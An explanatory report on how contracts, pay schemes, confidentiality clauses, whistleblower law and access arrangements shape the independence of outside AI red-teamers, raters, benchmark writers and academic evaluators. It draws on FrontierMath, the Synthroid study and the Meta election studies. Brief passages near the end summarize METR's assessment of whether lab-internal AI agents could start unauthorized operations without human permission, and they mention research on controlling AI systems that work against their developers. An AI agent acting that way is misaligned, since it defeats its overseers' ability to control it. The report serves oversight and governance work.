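Pay per task rewards speed, because a worker who finishes sooner can start another task. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among the problems American data workers face. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. Pay per task makes that shortcut more tempting. The contract should state which tools testers may use and include pay for checking their own results.

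Bounties and contests pay for valid findings. For example, one contest offered $300,000 in prizes to people who get past the safeguards of leading models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tester has 40 hours to run either 20 quick tests or one difficult test with a 50% chance of finding a serious fault. The table shows what the tester would earn under four pay schemes.

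| What the tester does | $100 an hour | $200 per completed test | $500 per valid finding | $100 per minor finding, $10,000 per serious one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs 20 quick tests and finds 20 minor faults | $4,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Runs one difficult test with a 50% chance of finding a serious fault | $4,000 | $200 | $250 on average | $5,000 on average |
| Runs 20 careful tests on a sound system and finds nothing | $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $0 |

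If a contract pays a flat $500 per finding, a tester earns 40 times as much by looking for minor faults as by looking for serious ones. Larger rewards can make serious faults pay better, but a tester who looks for them then has a 50% chance of earning nothing for a week's work.

Neither of the schemes that pay per finding gives anyone a reason to establish that a system is sound. A tester who suspects that a system is sound will earn more by trying another product. A developer therefore can't treat a lack of bounty reports as evidence of safety, since hundreds of people may have searched hard or nobody may have.

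Evidence from Google suggests that larger rewards attract more serious findings. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines the company's security bounty before and after July 2024, when Google raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the least sensitive systems unchanged. Over the next six months, findings from reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while the total number of flaws rose by about 37%. Google programs with unchanged rewards had no significant increase. Experienced researchers moved toward more valuable targets, and a few highly productive newcomers joined. The number of exceptional reports was small, and other events may explain part of the rise.

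Paying for findings also attracts poor reports. Most reports to Google don't lead to a confirmed flaw. Wang and colleagues note that AI-written reports greatly increased reviewers' workload across the industry in 2025. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites the decision by curl, a widely used software project, to end its bounty in January 2026. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) predicts that programs will increasingly pay for reports with good evidence instead of unsupported suspicions.

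The developer usually decides whether a finding is valid and how serious it is, so it can save money and avoid embarrassment by downgrading findings. Testers may not know in advance how much the developer will pay for a fault. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found only 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI faults, four of which paid less for them than for ordinary security flaws. The contract should include a price list for faults and let an outside expert settle disputes.

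Combining hourly pay with a bonus avoids most of these problems. With $4,000 for the 40 hours and another $3,000 for finding a serious fault, a tester would earn $5,500 on average for the difficult test and still earn $4,000 for careful work on a sound system. The bonus is a contingent payment, but it rewards news the developer would rather not hear, so it partly offsets the tester's hope of another contract. It could also tempt a tester to exaggerate, so anyone who judges a system's overall safety should get a fixed fee with no bonus.

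### Confidentiality and ownership

The excerpts from OpenAI's contract require testers to get approval before publishing. They also define the tester's own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so if OpenAI refused approval, the tester couldn't explain what was preventing publication.

The excerpts also cover the outputs of any model version still unreleased when the tester wants to publish. Developers test many versions that they never release, so a finding about one of them could stay secret indefinitely. Another excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets, which suggests OpenAI can accept a time limit.

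OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish without approval if they run their tests independently on the released model. A red-teamer who found a fault before launch could therefore repeat the test afterward and publish the result. But if the developer had fixed the fault by then, the new test wouldn't show that it had existed.

A better clause would list what is confidential and leave everything else open. The list could include the model's internal workings, unreleased product plans and instructions that would help an attacker. Testers should always be free to disclose who hired them, what they worked on and what restrictions they accepted. For repair work, secrecy about a fault could end when the developer fixes it or after 90 days, a common deadline in software security. An outside expert could decide whether a dangerous case needs longer.

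Testers also need to be able to talk to a doctor or therapist about the work. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites accounts of red-teamers with nightmares, intrusive thoughts and persistent guilt after acting out harmful roles with a model. Someone in that state may avoid the most disturbing tests or quit, so supporting testers also helps protect the findings.

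If the developer owns a red-teamer's methods and records, it can stop the red-teamer from reusing them to check whether the next model, or a competitor's, has the same fault. OpenAI's excerpts let testers use their own work for noncommercial research. A contract could go further by letting the tester keep ownership of the methods and records and giving the developer a permanent license to use them to fix its models.

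### What the FrontierMath contributors didn't know

In November 2024, the research organization Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark, or fixed set of problems for comparing AI models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, citing Epoch's job postings, put the pay at $300 to $1,000 per problem.

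Contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email their problems or put them in common online editing tools, so that the answers wouldn't leak. Many of them didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the benchmark and would receive most of the answers. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score of about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch's paper first acknowledged OpenAI's support that day.

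In January 2025 the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that Epoch still hadn't told many contributors about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that it had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, but not all, that an AI lab was paying, and it hadn't named the lab.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a 50-problem set that Epoch was still finalizing. For that set, OpenAI would receive only the problems. So when OpenAI announced o3's score, Epoch had not yet been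 able to check it on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked. Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed the score was legitimate.

Epoch gave two accounts of the secrecy. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had specifically barred Epoch from disclosing its funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later said it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. If the later account is right, Epoch could have given contributors a useful warning without breaking the contract. Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

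OpenAI had also promised not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. Several people in the discussion wanted the promise in writing, though one contributor doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept it. Others pointed out that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by scoring many experimental models on the problems and keeping the designs that do best. Some contributors may have taken part to warn the public about AI progress and may not have wanted to speed it up. Another participant thought the benefit of informing the public probably outweighed the harm of speeding up progress. No one in the discussion produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems.

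Epoch kept working with OpenAI, which commissioned a harder set of problems. But Epoch committed to telling all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclosing both publicly. It also began contacting the mathematicians individually.

Before writing any problems, the mathematicians needed to know that OpenAI was the sponsor, would own their work and would see their solutions. They also needed to know whether OpenAI could use the problems for training or repeated internal testing, whether competitors would get the same access, and when the public would learn of the arrangement. With that information, any of them could have refused, asked for more money or insisted that OpenAI never see the answers.

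A contract for test writers should answer these questions before work begins and require the writer's consent to later changes. If the sponsor won't allow itself to be named, the contract can at least say that an AI developer is paying and will receive the test answers.

Contract raters, who score a model's responses, may know even less about their client. The Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) describes a worker for the data company Mercor whose managers referred only to "the client." Raters can't declare a conflict of interest if they don't know whose system they are scoring. Hiding the name can help keep ratings impartial, as with blind scoring, but someone should first check each rater against a list of the companies involved.

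### Criticism, termination and the next invitation

A non-disparagement clause bars someone from criticizing the other party, even truthfully. The excerpts OpenAI has published from its tester agreements don't include one, but such clauses exist in the industry. In 2024, after public criticism, OpenAI released most former employees from theirs. A tester could break such a clause by calling a safeguard weak, so it is best to delete it. Defamation law already gives the developer a remedy for damaging false statements. If the developer insists on a clause, it should exempt truthful statements about the tests and the developer's response to them.

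A developer can also end the work when the findings become awkward. One outsourced red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another worked on a team that found a serious flaw in weather-prediction software. The defenders couldn't fix it, and angry leaders ordered the team to stop. These are individual accounts from a small group, so they don't show how common such orders are.

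Contract raters can lose their work just as suddenly. The Mercor worker's first project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor canceled it a few days later. Goreja, citing a WIRED report, wrote that more than 200 contract workers on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in 2025. Many linked the layoffs to their complaints about pay, job security and working conditions. Fortune (2025) had earlier covered a complaint over the treatment of such raters. One of them said their employer, GlobalLogic, introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a survey about pay. Workers who expect to lose their jobs for complaining about pay may also keep quiet about a dangerous model, although these disputes weren't about safety findings.

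The termination clause should require written reasons, payment of the full agreed fee and time to write up what the tester has found so far. An emergency stop can be legitimate, for example if a test starts to damage a live system, but the tester should still be paid in full and allowed to finish the report.

Re-invitation is harder to control. OpenAI has said it looks for new perspectives in later campaigns. That is a good reason to change testers, but it makes it hard to tell whether a company dropped someone for a harsh report. A developer could pick testers at random from the qualified members of its pool. It could also publish how often it re-invites testers who reported serious faults, compared with those who didn't.

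### Which whistleblower laws reach contractors

Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain dangers or violations, but many cover only employees. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models. It bars them from using a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

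LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that contractors and evaluation organizations fall outside this protection. California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations, also protects only employees. A contractor who works full time for one developer over a long period might persuade a court that they are an employee, but a red-teamer hired for a week would find this much harder. A rater employed by a staffing company has rights against that company, but not necessarily against the developer.

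Section 740 of New York's Labor Law goes further. It covers individual independent contractors who have no employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers self-employed people and the staff of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, but only when they report breaches of EU law in certain areas.

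American federal law protects some contractors in narrower situations:

- **Securities violations:** The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a public company's contractors if they report shareholder fraud. A separate Securities and Exchange Commission rule, 21F-17, bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency.
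- **Government contracts:** Employees of federal contractors and subcontractors have protection when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing connected with that work, as do people who provide personal services under federal contracts.
- **Trade secrets:** The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets employees, contractors and consultants disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

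None of these gives a red-teamer general protection for reporting that a legal but dangerous model is about to go on sale. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would come closer by barring developers from blacklisting independent contractors or giving them worse terms for reporting certain AI dangers and violations.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still only a bill when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) examined it in July, in a paper of the same name. They point out that it would not cover staff of evaluation organizations, who are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. They recommend covering anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They also propose that the law presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report.

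A developer can offer much of this protection by contract without waiting for the law. It can promise testers, and the staff of any organization it hires, the same reporting rights that SB 53 gives covered employees. The contract should let each person enforce that promise directly, because their employer may not want to sue a client. The contract can also include the 90-day rule. If the developer ends the work within 90 days of a serious safety report, it would then have to pay the rest of the fee unless it proves it had an unrelated reason.

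## Setting terms for university partnerships and grants

A red-teamer hired for a week usually has to accept the developer's terms. A professor is better placed to negotiate, because universities employ people to handle contracts and often guarantee the right to publish. But that guarantee offers little protection if the professor signs a contract the administration hasn't checked. One drug company used such a contract to keep a study out of print for years.

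### What each kind of support lets the developer decide

Developers support university research in at least six ways. Each gives them a different amount of control, and the details depend on the agreement.

| Support | What the developer usually decides | How it can affect the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | The recipient and the general subject | The professor may hope for another gift |
| Sponsored project | The question, and often the method, through an agreed plan of work | The contract may let the developer comment on a paper, delay it or block it |
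| Joint appointment | How the researcher spends part of the week | The company's employment contract may restrict what the researcher publishes |
| Student funding | Which students or topics get money | A student may fear losing a stipend or a mentor |
| Free model credits | Which projects get them and which uses are allowed | The developer can close the account |
| Private data or unreleased models | What the researcher can see | The researcher can't check what the developer left out |

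A gift formally gives the researcher the most freedom, because the university promises no particular work in return. It can still influence the researcher, and *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) cites evidence that even small gifts can make researchers feel they owe something back.

A company that supplies private data can influence the research method even if the contract gives it no say. Heiss and Freiling point out that a social media platform can choose its own definition of a concept and release only the data that match it. An AI developer could do the same by sharing only the conversations that its own filter had flagged as harmful. A professor who was free to study those conversations in any way would still learn nothing about the harmful ones the filter missed.

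A research office that tracks only grants will miss the most common tie between researchers and companies, which is past collaboration with company staff. Among the social media papers that Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined, such collaboration was more common than company funding, and employment by a company was fairly rare.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer academics

Anthropic's AI for Science program offers up to $50,000 in credits per project and is open to any researcher. Its August 2026 rules don't require approval of papers, but they let the company choose the recipients, set the size of each award and cancel the program at any time. Applicants give up any claim against Anthropic if it does cancel. Recipients must take part in surveys and interviews, and they allow Anthropic to use their names and photographs in advertising indefinitely without payment. A professor who evaluates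 Anthropic's models should ask to be exempt from the advertising clause, since a reviewer who appears in a developer's advertisements will look partial however careful the work is.

Some terms limit what researchers can study. When Anthropic announced the credits, it restricted biologists and chemists to its Opus-class models for the time being, because its Claude Fable models block professional biology queries. Safety researchers can apply for free credits under another program, but that program doesn't cover unreleased models.

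OpenAI gives researchers credits that last 12 months, work only on public models and can't be renewed. The credits stay with the university named in the application, and OpenAI says a researcher who moves has to apply again. These terms suit a short project better than a doctorate. A student who plans to test every new model for three years can't count on having credits after the first year.

OpenAI doesn't ask to approve this research either. Under its *Sharing & publication policy*, it welcomes papers about its models but may take "appropriate actions to protect our users" when a paper concerns security or misuse. That could mean anything from a quick repair to a closed account. OpenAI's usage policies also apply to safety researchers, whose work can look much like misuse. Red-teamers should therefore get written permission for their methods before they start.

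Terms for unreleased models can be stricter. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to test o3-mini before its release. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed OpenAI to read the researchers' prompts and the model's answers to enforce the terms, and to stop their access. OpenAI could therefore have seen an awkward result before the researcher wrote about it.

With ordinary credits, the main risk is that the support ends before the work is finished. A university can prepare for this by reserving enough of its own money to rerun the most important tests at the normal price.

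### The levothyroxine study

Levothyroxine replaces a hormone that an underactive thyroid fails to make. In the 1980s one brand, Synthroid, dominated an American market worth $600 million a year. In 1987 its maker, Flint Laboratories, asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to compare it with three competing products. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997) reports that both sides expected the study to favor Synthroid. The year before, Dong had published a letter naming it as one of two preferred products.

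The contract Dong signed in 1988 set out the design and the analysis in detail. It also had a confidentiality clause under which the data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. The University of California banned such clauses and allowed sponsors 30 days to comment on a paper, plus 60 more if someone needed to file a patent. But the university did not generally require central review of these contracts until 1993, and Dong assumed the clause was routine.

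By the end of 1990 she had found that all four products were bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbed them to the same extent and at the same rate. Her team estimated that switching to the cheaper ones could save $356 million a year.

Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years trying to discredit the study. Its staff had visited about three times a year during the research and had raised only small problems. Now the company listed scores of faults, including not following procedures that the protocol had never required. It complained to the university's chancellor, vice chancellors and several department heads. Two university investigations found only minor problems that were easy to correct.

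The journal *JAMA* accepted Dong's paper in November 1994 and planned to publish it on January 25, 1995, but she withdrew it 12 days before. One university lawyer had told her that clauses like hers had never stopped a publication, but a new lawyer said the university wouldn't defend the researchers if Boots sued. The company was up for sale, and the university feared large damages if the paper lowered the price. BASF bought the company for $1.4 billion that March.

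Company employees then published Dong's data themselves. Their article reached the opposite conclusion, gave her team no credit and appeared in a journal where one of them was an associate editor. The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the affair in April 1996. In November the Food and Drug Administration told the company that it had broken the law in promoting Synthroid, and the company stopped blocking the paper later that month. *JAMA* published the paper, with its content unchanged, in April 1997, more than six years after Dong had the results.

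The Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997) reported that the delay may have cost American consumers more than $2 billion. That is about six years of the savings Dong's team had estimated, so it assumes nearly everyone would have switched. Users of Synthroid later sued, and The Nation reported that the company offered nearly $100 million to settle. If both figures are roughly right, suppressing the study may have been profitable even though the company was caught.

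Rennie was a deputy editor of *JAMA*, so he wasn't a neutral witness. The company denied threatening the researchers, and its president said he had stopped a flawed study that would have put patients at risk. Rennie thought the university should have asked a court to rule on the clause, and he doubted that the company would have sued if the university had stood behind its staff. The university did neither, so no one knows whether the company would have sued.

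The company's money also affected people who had never signed anything. Members of the American Thyroid Association, which got more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from the company, narrowly voted down a letter asking the company to allow publication. Rennie had trouble finding thyroid experts without ties to the company to review the paper. AI is a similarly small field, and if a professor gets into a dispute with a leading developer, many colleagues may have a reason to stay out of it.

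Restrictive contracts were common at the time. Rennie cites a Carnegie Mellon study of research centers that universities ran with industry. It found that 35% of the signed agreements let the sponsor delete information from a publication, 53% let it delay publication and 30% allowed both.

### What medical schools would accept by 2005

*Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (Mello, Clarridge and Studdert, 2005) surveyed the administrators who negotiate these contracts at 107 of 122 American medical schools about which clauses they would sign. According to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*, 93% would refuse an agreement that kept researchers from publishing negative results. More than 85% would refuse to let a sponsor revise the manuscript or decide whether to publish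 it.

They agreed much less about other ways to influence a paper:

| Clause | Would allow | Would refuse | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor may draft the manuscript | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| The sponsor may insert its own statistical analyses | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Researchers may not share the data with others after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

A school could therefore refuse to give the company a veto and still let it write the paper. Croasdale (2005), in *Drug trial agreements called into question*, reported that many schools made concessions to win drug companies' money. Disputes also continued after signing, and 17% of the administrators had dealt with at least one over data in the previous year.

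The survey recorded what administrators said they would sign, and real contracts may have been weaker. In 2001 the editors of leading medical journals asked that authors have full access to the data and control over publication. Duke Health describes a survey that compared contracts with these rules. At the typical medical school, only 1% of agreements for multi-site trials required that authors have independent access to all the data, compared with 50% at schools that coordinated such trials.

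### What registration changed

Journal editors had more success with a rule they could enforce themselves. In 2004 they announced that, starting in 2005, they would publish a trial only if its organizers had registered it before enrolling patients. A 2007 federal law then required many trials to post their results in a public database. These changes made it harder for a company to hide the existence of a trial whose result it disliked.

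Registration also makes researchers name their main outcome in advance, so they can't pick whichever one looks best afterward. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large, US government-funded heart and lung trials. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because treatments may also have become harder to improve on.

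Someone has to compare the finished paper with the plan. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, checked 323 trials. Fewer than half had adequate registrations, and in 31% of those, the outcome in the register did not match the one in the paper.

Some journals go further and accept papers, called registered reports, based on the study plan, before anyone has results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of registered reports in psychology and 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap. Another advantage for AI evaluations is that the developer knows from the start that the journal intends to publish whatever the result.

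### The Meta election studies

The most ambitious attempt to combine these safeguards with a technology company's private data began in 2020, when Meta agreed to let outside academics study how its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, affected that year's US presidential election. Facebook (2020) promised that the researchers would register their plans, publish in open-access journals and share de-identified data. It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project and comment on it publicly.

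The academics took no money from Meta. Joshua Tucker, who led them with Talia Stroud, told Bloomberg's Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence." Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes the other terms. Meta could reject a study design only if it was illegal, infeasible or a threat to privacy. It couldn't censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text.

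The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, Meta showed thousands of users posts in chronological order instead of ranking them by algorithm. In another, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Meta reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% for some of the roughly 23,000 users in the study. Neither change had a detectable effect on political polarization over three months. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence."

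Michael Wagner disagreed in part. He had watched about 350 online meetings, read drafts and emails, and carried out 41 interviews. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), he stood by his judgment that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project shouldn't be a model for others. He said the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta.

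The contract gave the academics control of the writing, but much of the study depended on what Meta allowed. Meta paid for the research, and only its staff could work with the raw data about individual users. The academics checked code and watched analyses on a shared screen. Meta also rejected ideas for testing new features that might reduce polarization. For one paper, the academics asked for data on who followed whom on the platform, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that Meta had other kinds of network data that the team could have used. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

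Meta also influenced the order of the work. The team planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first. They told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. The academics agreed, and there were innocent reasons to start there, since experiments were quicker to analyze and more likely to get into a leading journal. But the public first heard from the project that changing Facebook made little difference. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Wagner later wrote that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers."

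The academics did win some arguments. Meta wanted to release a statement about the results before the papers came out, but held it back when Tucker and Stroud objected. When Meta did release it, *Science* disputed its interpretation of the results, and Wagner agreed that parts of it went beyond the evidence. Andrew Guess, who led two of the papers, thinks better of the arrangement than Wagner does and calls it a successful model for collaboration.

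Refusing Meta's money removed one tie, but it also limited who could take part. Wagner pointed out that the academics needed money from elsewhere for research assistants and a public relations firm, which many researchers outside rich universities couldn't have found. Refusing the money also didn't remove older ties. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues disclose past consulting work on a matter related to Meta and travel to a Meta event at the company's expense, among other ties.

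### The algorithm that changed during the experiment

Meta ran the experiments from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the same period to limit false claims about voter fraud. The comparison group was users who kept Facebook's standard feed, so the changes altered that group's feed for part of the experiment. Guess and his coauthors didn't report the changes in their paper.

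That paper had found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithm's feed than of the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around the time of the changes. As a rough illustration, suppose 10% of the chronological feed was untrustworthy, which would put the algorithm's feed at 5.9%. If the emergency changes had already lowered the algorithm's share by 24%, the usual algorithm's share would have been about 7.8%, only 22% below the chronological feed's. The true correction could be quite different, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the changes didn't cover exactly the same dates as the experiment.

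Pre-registration couldn't catch this problem because it covered only the academics' plans, and Meta had made no similar record of what it might do to its own product. Bagchi and colleagues warned that a company could temporarily improve its algorithm to look better if it knew researchers were studying it.

*Science* published the criticism in September 2024, with a reply from the original authors and Thorp and Vinson's editorial, *Context matters in social media* (2024). The original paper had already said that a different ranking system might have produced different results. According to Heiss and Freiling, the authors now acknowledged that the emergency changes could have affected their findings. Meta said it had been open about the changes. Courthouse News reported Wagner's view that the company had announced them publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

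The argument then moved to who had defined the measurements. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the project's academics, rejected the charge that Meta had controlled how they coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objected that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories make their findings harder to replicate. The *Nature* paper partly supports both positions. Its academic authors chose the design and the analysis, but Facebook's software estimated each user's politics, and Facebook decided which accounts counted as repeat sources of misinformation. The results were consistent when the authors left out users whose politics were hard for the software to classify, but that check can't show whether the software classified the remaining users correctly.

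### Steps for a research office or doctoral student

The research office should first check the contract for a veto over publication, reading the definition of confidential information as well as the section on publishing. Dong's veto was in a confidentiality clause. If "confidential" includes the study's data or results, the developer can block the paper. Refusing such a clause is normal in medicine, so a developer can't reasonably treat it as hostile. The levothyroxine case shows what a veto can do, but no one seems to have tested whether universities that refuse vetoes produce more candid research. A student should never sign alone, and should ask whether the university will pay for a legal defense if the developer objects to a paper.

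Developers need time to check that a draft doesn't reveal private data or an unfixed weakness. The contract can allow 30 days for this and treat silence as consent. The 30 days should start with the first full draft and shouldn't restart with each revision. The developer should be able to request removal only of the kinds of information listed in the contract. A cap on review time ought to prevent a delay like Dong's, but this is an assumption. The University of California had a cap at the time, but it didn't protect her because her contract had bypassed it.

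The next step is to register the analysis plan publicly before testing begins. This step has the best evidence behind it, although the evidence comes from medicine and psychology. For an AI model, the plan should name the exact version and settings, the number of attempts at each task, the scoring method and the result that would count as a failure. The developer should agree in writing to log any change to the model, its instructions or its filters during the study. The researcher can check this by asking the model the same 50 questions every day and looking for a sudden shift in the answers.

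Researchers should save every prompt, answer and timestamp on university computers from the first day. *JAMA* could judge Dong's study on its merits because she had the data, but the study couldn't be published while the veto stood. If the developer can't hand over private data, an outside archive may be able to hold them. The University of Michigan keeps data from the Meta project and lets approved researchers use them to check the findings. Such an archive holds only what the company chose to collect and release, so researchers can't use it to correct a bad classifier.

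Some projects can avoid using the developer's data. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) describes an article by Tucker and Jenny Allen responding to a study that used a browser extension to reorder people's social media feeds. The extension meant the researchers didn't need the platform's cooperation. AI researchers can similarly test models that anyone can download, which no developer can alter halfway through a test.

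A sponsor's money shouldn't go directly to a student studying that sponsor. The department can put it in a general fund and guarantee the student's stipend until the end of the degree, whatever happens to the project. If, hypothetically, a student has two years left at $45,000 a year, the department needs $90,000 in reserve. No study appears to have measured whether this makes students more candid, and they still depend on the developer's data. An assistant professor was lead author on one of the Meta papers and needed it for a tenure decision, but the team finished other papers first. A thesis should include enough work on public models for the student to graduate without the developer's help.

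Finally, the university should publish the agreement along with the paper. In Psychiatric News' *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship* (2005), Mello argued that sharing more information about these contracts would help medical schools agree on standards. Publication would let readers see what the developer could refuse, and it might discourage developers from asking for embarrassing clauses, though that is an assumption. The contract alone wouldn't have revealed most of what Wagner saw at Meta, and few projects can find an observer willing to spend more than 500 hours in meetings. An easier substitute for an observer is an appendix listing every request for data or tests that the developer turned down, with the developer's reasons.

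The researcher should also send the agreement to the journal and ask for an editor and reviewers without ties to the developer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that editors with recent industry ties handled 35% of the social media papers whose editors they could identify. None of the published papers disclosed those ties.

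## Keeping access from depending on the verdict

A university can save money in case a developer cancels its credits, but it can't buy access to a model that the developer hasn't released. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can allow less access next time.

### What a developer can give without paying

Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic provided access and information that METR couldn't have bought elsewhere. METR had ten business days with the model, including a view of its reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff.

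Access also improves an evaluator's standing. Anthropic printed METR's summary in the model's system card, where journalists, lawmakers and donors could see it. An evaluator that sees models early can attract specialists who want to study them and charities that want to fund the work. If it loses access, it may also lose those specialists and charities, even though none of the money came from the developer.

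A developer can punish an evaluator without shutting it out, by sending the next model late, allowing fewer days for testing or answering questions slowly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may work against their developers. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the two organizations couldn't query the model involved. They had planned two days at OpenAI, which later agreed to further visits, for a total of six days. There is no sign that either developer was punishing anyone, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether a developer limited access out of resentment or because it was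 busy.

Bak-Coleman imagined an evaluator who writes a favorable report partly because he fears that the company won't invite him back. He argued that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal that fear. Disclosure rules work better for ties that already exist, such as shares or a contract.

### An evaluator that depends on three developers

The expected-loss formula can show how much pressure this creates. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator takes no money from developers and raises $3 million a year from charities, with its work at each of three developers accounting for $1 million. It estimates a 95% chance of keeping its access to a developer after a favorable report and a 75% chance after a critical one.

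| After a critical report on one developer | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only that developer reacts | 0.20 × $1 million | $200,000 |
| The other two also become 5 percentage points less likely to renew | $200,000 + 2 × 0.05 × $1 million | $300,000 |
| All three react equally | 3 × 0.20 × $1 million | $600,000 |
| Only that developer reacts, but the charities will fund only a comparison of all three | 0.20 × $3 million | $600,000 |

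An evaluator whose whole budget depended on one developer would also risk losing $600,000. Working with three developers therefore reduces the pressure by two-thirds, but only if the other two don't care how the evaluator treated the first and donors would still fund the remaining work. An evaluator can ask its donors in advance whether they would keep paying if one developer withdrew.

### METR's account of its working relationships

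METR's own work provides the clearest direct evidence that access affects a review. From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that such agents could plausibly start small unauthorized operations but couldn't make those operations very hard to stop.

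In a note to the report's summary, METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies." It said this had affected the project's design and some smaller decisions. For example, METR set a fairly high bar for challenging companies' redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

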